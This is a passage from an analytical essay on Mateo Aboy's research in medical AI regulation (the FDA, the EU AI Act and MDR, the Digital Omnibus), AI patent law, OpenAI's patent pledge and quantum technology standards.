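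Their most practical recommendation is that the FDA's 510(k) review examine a device's algorithm and training data as well as its hardware. The review concentrates on hardware, so a device with an entirely new algorithm can pass as equivalent to an old one. In one case, a digital cough detector relied on a medical tape recorder as its predicate.

### The EU AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation

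The EU already had demanding device rules in its Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), and in 2024 it added the AI Act, which covers AI in all sectors. Aboy, Minssen and Effy Vayena, a bioethicist at ETH Zurich, explained how the two laws fit together in *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024). The paper uses draft numbering in places, so the Articles 61 and 62 it cites, on monitoring and incident reports, are Articles 72 and 73 of the final Act.

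Under the EU AI Act, AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk, the most strictly regulated category of permitted AI. The maker must manage risks (Article 9), check its training and test data for suitability and bias (Article 10), keep automatic logs (Article 12) and provide for human oversight (Article 14). It must also document the system's design, training and testing in more detail than the FDA requires for a 510(k) or De Novo device.

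Much of this resembles what the MDR already requires, and the article's most useful advice is about avoiding duplicate paperwork. Article 11(2) allows one technical file for both laws, so a maker can add the AI information to its existing device file. Article 17 likewise lets it add the AI duties to its existing quality management system (QMS) for devices. The EU's 2025 guidance on the two laws, MDCG 2025-6, has since encouraged makers to integrate them in this way, according to *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026) from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

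The article also states incorrectly that even Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, will need a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to check products before sale) if they contain AI. Makers of most Class I devices certify the devices themselves. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product already needs third-party assessment under its own sector's law. A self-certified device does not meet the second condition. RAPS gives the example of a digital toothbrush with AI, and MDCG 2025-6 also links high-risk status to the involvement of a notified body. The article's claim is inconsistent with its own explanation of the Act's timetable, which mentions the third-party condition.

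The mistake affects few products. Servy, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges*, note that the MDR's Rule 11 often moves software into a higher class, so most medical AI needs a notified body anyway. But the mistake does weaken one argument, because the AI Act gives notified bodies more to check on devices they would already have reviewed, rather than sending them many new Class I manufacturers.

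### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

Besides more time, industry associations for device makers wanted a single route through the MDR, and the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act where sector rules take the lead. The negotiators refused, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A&O Shearman (2026) confirms that the final text keeps the main compromises of the May agreement. Medical devices remain under both the MDR and the Act, although machinery did get relief from overlapping rules, as the European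 Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026) after the vote.

Two smaller changes may help. The Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes an equivalent, though makers must meet both until it does. The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", so AI that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience no longer makes a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger health. The 2024 article by Aboy and his co-authors treated even a minor AI part of a device as high-risk, so it needs a second correction here. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time, which is largely fair for medical devices.

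### A diagnostic device with a language model

A program that reads chest scans and marks possible tumours is a medical device because its purpose is diagnosis. Rule 11 places it above Class I, so a notified body must assess it. It therefore meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is a high-risk AI system.

Its maker now adds another company's large language model to turn the results into a written report. Aboy, Minssen and Vayena use a case like this to show where the two laws fit together badly. Whether the MDR applies depends on a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Inside the device, it is part of a product intended for diagnosis. The maker is responsible for the whole device, while the model's supplier has separate duties under Article 53 of the AI Act, including giving technical information to companies that build on the model.

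The language model probably does not count as mere user assistance under the Omnibus, because a patient may go untreated if the report leaves out a tumour that the scan program found. Paul Weiss, another law firm, warns that realistic failures can make a component high-risk whatever its stated purpose.

The maker must therefore test the two parts together. Suppose the scan program finds 95% of tumours and the language model omits 2% of those from its reports. A doctor who relies on the report will learn of about 93% of the tumours (0.95 × 0.98). The combined file should give that figure as well as the scan program's own score, and the logs should keep the original finding beside the text so that someone can trace an omission.

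Training data are harder to deal with. Under Article 10, the maker should know where the data came from and how they might be biased, but the maker did not train the language model and may learn little from the supplier. Updates raise the problem of 2020 in a new form, because a new version from the supplier changes the device even when its maker has done nothing. The maker's QMS therefore has to treat the update as a design change and require new tests.

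### Small firms, notified bodies and static law

Aboy and his co-authors also worry that double regulation will burden small firms most. Similar terms may mean different things in the two laws, and a start-up cannot keep a large regulatory team. They cite a survey in which smaller companies described the MDR alone as an "existential threat". The Act offers small firms simplified documentation, but the Commission had yet to write the form. They also ask whether the Act could weaken Europe's strong position in medical AI patents. The patent data is poor support for these concerns, because Europe's leaders in the patent map are Siemens and Philips, which can afford the lawyers.

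Servy and colleagues offer a more concrete case. In a pilot with 174 arthritis patients, an algorithm had recognised disease flares from step counts with a sensitivity and specificity above 94%. They planned a trial with 800 patients, then abandoned it. Permission for the trial would have required nearly as much documentation as permission to sell the product. They blame both laws but also report technical difficulties. The MDR probably contributed more than the AI Act, whose high-risk duties were not yet in force.

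The worry about notified bodies is the best supported. A shortage of them had forced the EU to extend the MDR's deadlines, and the 2024 article predicted the same problem for the AI Act. Minssen put the risk of regulating first bluntly in Busch (2024), *Europe strikes first*: "We were not necessarily best, but we were first." Two years later, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards, guidance and assessment arrangements were not ready.

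Finally, Aboy and colleagues object that a fixed law cannot keep up with AI. The Act's first draft, in 2021, did not cover generative models, and legislators added them late in the negotiations. Aboy and colleagues contrast this with the United Kingdom, which gave its existing regulators a set of non-binding principles and left each to apply them in its own field. For medical AI, that means guidance from the medicines and devices regulator. The British approach is easier to revise, but it gives a patient or a competitor less to enforce. Aboy and colleagues rely on the government's own account of its merits and have no results to compare. The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend its law before the duties take effect, though so far it has changed the timetable more than the content.

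### The case for AI-specific duties

Defenders of the Act answer that device law was not written for software that learns. According to RAPS, the MDR requires clinical evidence but does not prescribe in detail how a maker must manage its training data, or require automatic logs in as much detail as the Act does. Risk management under the MDR covers health and safety, while the Act also covers discrimination. For example, a skin-cancer program trained mostly on pale skin can score well on average and still miss cancers in darker skin. Article 10 of the Act requires the maker to look for that gap before selling the product.

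Evidence from the United States supports the argument for better monitoring. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the FDA's adverse-event reports for about 950 AI devices and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing their safety. The system was designed to record broken hardware, so it can easily miss a program that is slightly wrong for one group of patients.

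Some critics want the EU to go further. Thomas Ploug of Aalborg University and colleagues argue that controls on manufacturers leave patients without a say, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*. They propose rights to an explanation, to a second opinion and to refuse AI-based diagnosis or treatment planning. Servy and colleagues, despite their frustration, also call strict requirements essential.

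The defenders have the stronger argument on data and logs, where the MDR leaves real gaps. But these duties may not need a separate law, since the EU could write them into the MDR and give makers one set of rules to follow. The Commission proposed something close to this in December 2025, with device law as the main framework and the AI Act applying to medical devices only to a limited extent. The proposal was still under debate in September 2026, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Unless it passes in time, makers will have to comply with both laws from August 2028.

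## AI inventions, quantum technology and the present role (2022 to 2026)

Aboy is Director of Research in Technology and Law at Cambridge. In August 2026 his website also listed him as a member of Inter-CeBIL, LML and the university's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law (CIPIL), and as a fellow at the Stanford Center for Responsible Quantum Technology. It did not mention Oregon Tech or Oxford, although a 2024 paper lists Oxford as his affiliation. Oregon Tech's undated staff page still lists him as a tenured full professor, but the page may be old, because it gives his Cambridge title as principal research scholar, which is not his present one. There is no good evidence that he is still connected with either institution.

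Besides his work on medical devices, Aboy has written with colleagues since 2024 about the rules that decide whether an AI invention can be patented.

### Who counts as the inventor

A US patent application must name its inventors, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit held that they must be human, so an AI system does not qualify. In February 2024 the USPTO issued guidance on the more common case, in which a person invents something with an AI system's help. The guidance borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 decision on when a collaborator counts as a joint inventor. The person had to make a "significant contribution" to the invention, for example by defining a specific problem, modifying the AI's output or building a specialised system.

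Aboy, Liddell and Aparajita Lath of the National Law School of India University examined this guidance in *Inventorship in the age of AI* (2025). According to LML's summary, they questioned whether a test designed for human collaborators was suitable, and whether anyone can reliably tell a "specific" prompt from a "general" one. They also asked whether the human must contribute more than an ordinarily skilled person would. They expected the human-inventor rule to leave a growing number of inventions without an inventor, and therefore without a patent, which could discourage investment in AI-generated discoveries such as drugs. They predicted the USPTO would have to revise its guidance.

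A contributor to the intellectual property blog The IPKat (2024) had been less worried, and thought that almost any valuable AI-assisted invention would involve a significant human contribution, at least until artificial general intelligence arrives. That forecast becomes less likely to hold as AI systems do more of the inventing themselves.

On 26 November 2025, the USPTO withdrew the earlier document entirely. Its *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) applies the same legal standard whether or not the inventor used AI. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, explains that the *Pannu* test now applies only where several humans contributed. For one person working with an AI system, the test is conception, meaning that the person must have formed a definite and complete idea of the claimed invention. Garg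 and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call this a significant policy shift.

Aboy and his co-authors were right about the revision, and the office abandoned the use of *Pannu* that they had questioned, but their larger worry remains. Suppose a chemist asks a model for molecules that block a certain enzyme, tests the fifty it proposes and finds one that works. Under the 2024 guidance, she could argue that her testing was a significant contribution. Now she must show that she conceived the molecule, although its structure came from the model. She may still have a case, because US courts sometimes treat a successful experiment as completing the conception of a chemical compound. The patent lawyers at Osha Attorneys think US law offers little clarity on whether selecting, testing or refining an AI's result makes someone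 an inventor.

### How much an applicant must disclose

Inventors must explain their inventions to the public in return for a patent. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires a description clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry the invention out. In *The sufficiency of disclosure of AI inventions*, Aboy, Lath and colleagues (2024) explain why AI makes this harder. An AI system is a generic model until training turns it into a specialised system that solves a particular problem, so the training data and process are part of what defines the invention. Aboy and colleagues add that the mere idea of using AI is often obvious, because AI can solve problems in so many fields. The applicant's real contribution may therefore lie in the data and training, which companies often prefer to keep secret.

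A European case from Aboy's first field illustrates the problem. In T 161/18, decided in May 2020, the applicant used a neural network to calculate blood pressure in the aorta from measurements taken at the body's periphery. The application did not explain how to train the network, saying only that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. As Reddie & Grose's *Artificial intelligence, insufficiency and inventive step* recounts, the European Patent Office's appeal board found the disclosure insufficient and the invention obvious, and another board reached the same conclusions in a medical case in 2022. Omitting the training details can thus defeat an application on both grounds, because nobody can build the system without them and only the idea of using a neural network remains.

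In *The sufficiency of disclosure of medical artificial intelligence patents* (2024), Aboy, Price and colleagues found substantial gaps of this kind in medical AI patents and called for better guidelines for examiners. Some of the patents counted in Aboy's earlier patent map may therefore be hard to defend in court, since a rival can challenge a granted patent for insufficient disclosure.

How much disclosure is enough remains uncertain. In a law firm's sponsored article, *Shedding light on the black box*, Kampmann and Maidl (2026) use six European appeal decisions to identify the minimum, and note how far short of it some applicants fall. Such decisions show which applications are hopeless more clearly than they show how much a careful applicant must disclose. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, but it could describe where the data came from, how experts labelled them and how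 the model was trained, in enough detail for another team to repeat the work with its own patients.

### Emotional Perception

The company Emotional Perception AI applied for a UK patent on a system that recommends music or other media files likely to produce a similar emotional response to a given file. Its neural network learns to predict how similarly people describe two tracks, using only physical features such as tempo and tone. It can then recommend a track that nobody has described.

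European and UK law exclude "programs for computers" from patents, but only if the applicant claims a program "as such". The UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) refused the application on this ground, the High Court overturned the refusal, and the Court of Appeal restored it. Aboy discussed the case at CIPIL's 2025 conference in a talk titled "Are Artificial Neural Networks (ANNs) Computer Programs?". The Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences' *Annual Report 2024-2025* lists the talk but does not give his answer.

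The UK Supreme Court ruled on 11 February 2026, in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents*, that a neural network is a computer program. The judges defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind, including an analogue or quantum computer, can follow to manipulate data. A neural network fits this definition because it applies weights and other mathematical operations to numbers, whatever machine it runs on.

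The company still won its appeal. For twenty years UK courts had followed *Aerotel*, which required a new technical contribution outside the excluded categories. The Supreme Court replaced that test with the European Patent Office's "any hardware" approach, under which a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves physical hardware, however ordinary. Because a neural network has to run on hardware, calling it a program no longer defeats the claim, and the answer to the question in Aboy's title matters less than it did.

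The difficulty now comes at a later stage, because examiners must take an "intermediate step" in which they discard every feature that does not contribute to the invention's technical character. They then judge novelty and inventiveness on what remains. A heart monitor that uses a neural network to spot irregular beats should do well, since the European Patent Office's guidelines give it as an example of a technical contribution. A music recommendation is harder to defend, because if an examiner treats a better match of moods as non-technical, little remains to assess except an ordinary computer.

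The Supreme Court had heard no detailed argument on this step and sent the case back to the UKIPO. A UKIPO examination report of 28 May 2026 concluded that the claims lacked an inventive step, according to the patent firm GJE's *Emotional Perception*. After an August hearing, the hearing officer refused the application again and insisted that his reasoning followed the Supreme Court's. The company's lawyer blamed "archaic thinking", World IP Review reported on 2 October 2026 in *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’*.

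Other applicants have a little guidance. The UKIPO's *Search and examination of UK patent applications under the Patents Act 1977* now sets out the three-step procedure. In *UK IPO's new software patent guidance* (2026), Carpmaels & Ransford welcomes the July update but expects it to have limited practical effect, since applicants must still argue over which features are technical. Marks & Clerk notes in *Rewriting the rules* that the office's practice note contains no UK examples and does not make clear how examiners will identify technical character.

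### What OpenAI promised

On 11 October 2024 OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) reported that lawyers suspected OpenAI was preparing for lawsuits, including some from firms that exist mainly to enforce patents.

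Aboy and Gabriela Lenarczyk, a frequent co-author of his, examined the pledge in light of the first court ruling on such a promise. In 2020 Moderna said it would not enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic. It changed its position in March 2022 and later sued Pfizer and BioNTech. In 2024 the High Court in London held that Moderna had been free to withdraw its promise. As the title of the Petrie-Flom Center's *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024) indicates, standard wording helped end the pledge early.

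OpenAI's pledge is looser than Moderna's. Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025), in *OpenAI's patent pledge*, point out that it sets broad conditions on other people's behaviour and does not explicitly state how long it lasts. Both weaknesses make it harder to enforce and risky to rely on. A start-up could build a product around a patented OpenAI method, and OpenAI could then claim that the start-up had harmed it by publishing a security flaw or merely by taking customers. The law firm MBHB, in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems*, calls such pledges "unenforceable non-commitments". That goes slightly too far, because a court might still protect someone who relied on the pledge before OpenAI withdrew it. But an American court need not follow the Moderna ruling, and a company making a large investment would be wise to ask OpenAI for a licence.

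### Standards before statutes

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of matter and light at very small scales to compute, communicate securely or take measurements. Aboy first studied them through their patents, which he mapped in 2022 with Minssen and Mauritz Kop, the founder of the Stanford centre. In a related paper they considered whether intellectual property could give a few quantum computing companies too much market power.

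His best-known proposal on the subject is *Quantum technology governance: A standards-first approach*, which he published in *Science* in 2025 with Kop, Glenn Cohen and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich (TUM). They argue that voluntary international standards should come before legislation. The technology is young and its uses are uncertain, so a detailed statute would rest largely on guesses. Countries that legislate separately may also end up with incompatible rules for a field that depends on international cooperation. Standards are easier to revise than legislation and can apply across borders.

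Much of the institutional structure for setting quantum standards already exists. LML's summary of the article mentions a joint technical committee on quantum technologies set up by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Standards bodies are already working on terminology, interoperability, security and risk management, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Promote Global Standards Over Regulation as a More Flexible Path* (2025).

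Aboy and his co-authors would add a quality management system for quantum technology to these technical standards. It would cover ethical, legal and social questions as well as ordinary risk management. The model comes from medical devices, a field in which Aboy is a certified auditor. For example, a company that makes a quantum sensor able to detect hidden spaces underground would record the foreseeable harms, including covert surveillance, and decide how to limit them. It would then test those measures, monitor how customers use the sensor and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor would check that the company follows its own procedures. If legislation came later, the company could use its existing records to show much of its compliance.

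Medical devices offer a precedent for that last step. In February 2026 the FDA began applying a quality regulation built on ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers. The precedent is less helpful on the order of events, because the United States and the EU both had binding device rules before ISO published that standard in 1996. Those rules gave manufacturers a strong reason to adopt it. A quantum company would have no such legal duty, although large customers could insist on certification.

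Standards often take several years because committees work by consensus, and late standards helped to delay the EU's high-risk AI duties. *‘Scale Quantum, not bureaucracy’* draws on a year of following quantum standardisation meetings and on interviews with nine senior figures. It found that technological uncertainty and premature timing complicated coordination, and that the meetings also served as an outlet for geopolitical tensions. It may therefore be too early for some standards in a field that is too immature for legislation.

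Another objection is that large companies can pay engineers to spend years in the meetings where standards are written, while small firms and public-interest groups often cannot. A quantum company could also try to get its patented technology written into a standard that rivals need to meet, a risk similar to the one Aboy and Sherkow had warned about with the FDA's De Novo route. ISO and IEC ask patent owners to declare whether they will license on reasonable terms, which reduces the risk, but companies can still dispute the price.

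Standards committees also lack the authority of an elected legislature. In its account of the article, TUM (2025) stresses that standards can precede political regulation but do not replace it, and that binding rules remain the task of democratic institutions. This is sound in principle, but once an industry has built its products around a standard, legislators will find it hard to require something different.

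The EU's planned Quantum Act will test the idea. In *A Strategic Framework for the European Quantum Act*, Kop and Forrest recommend a standards-first approach to it. In *ELSA as an asset to the EU Quantum Act*, Schmidt, Seskir and Vermaas (2026) want legislators to take a broader approach and build ethical and social expertise into the technology's development, rather than confining it to risk assessment and later regulation. Their recommendations include continuous technology assessment and a larger voice for marginalised groups. A quality management system could accommodate some of this, but it works best once someone has decided which harms matter. Standards committees are well placed to agree on how to measure a quantum computer's error rate, but they have a much weaker claim to decide how far a government may use quantum sensors to watch people.

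Aboy writes about binding law as well as voluntary rules. With Minssen and Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci, he is editing *Quantum Technology Governance*, a Springer book that LML's latest annual report lists as forthcoming. He co-wrote its chapters on EU cybersecurity law, on export controls for quantum computers, and on the choice between patents, trade secrets and open innovation. Another forthcoming project, a patent landscape of cancer diagnostics, uses the methods of his earlier work on gene patents.

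### Language models in research and in human roles

Aboy has also co-written several papers on how people should use AI. Most have a different lead author, often Sebastian Porsdam Mann or Brian Earp, so they are weaker evidence of his views than the patent studies he led.

Clinical trial plans often contain flaws that waste time and exclude suitable patients. In a 2025 paper led by Johnathon Liddicoat, the group proposes that medicines regulators develop language models specialised in trial design. The bodies that judge whether treatments are worth paying for would then adapt the models, and researchers would use them to improve their plans. Regulators are sensible developers because they hold unusually good records of past trials. But they would need to avoid approving a trial simply because its design followed their own model's advice.

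In "Chat-IRB?" and a related paper, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and others discuss the committees that review the ethics of research on humans, which can be slow and inconsistent. The group suggests training models on ethics literature and a committee's own past decisions, so that they can screen applications and identify similar cases that were decided differently. People would still make the final decision. Past decisions may contain mistakes, however, and a model trained on them could repeat those mistakes more consistently. The group recognises the risk of over-reliance and calls for pilot studies.

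*AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (2025), by ten authors, extends the argument to scientific journals. The group mainly argues that supervised use of language models could catch errors, speed up reviews and lighten reviewers' workload without replacing human judgement. They weigh these benefits against the risks of invented facts, breaches of confidentiality, and attempts by authors to manipulate the model.

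The broadest of these papers is *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), which Earp led with a large group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and AI researchers. They argue that the right norms for an AI system depend on its role. People expect different things of a tutor, an employee and a romantic partner, and designers now build AI systems for all three roles. Human norms do not automatically apply to AI systems, because these systems do not tire and, the group assumes, have no conscious experience. A chatbot does not need the rest an employee does, for example, but a user who confides in a chatbot therapist has the same interest in confidentiality as any other patient.
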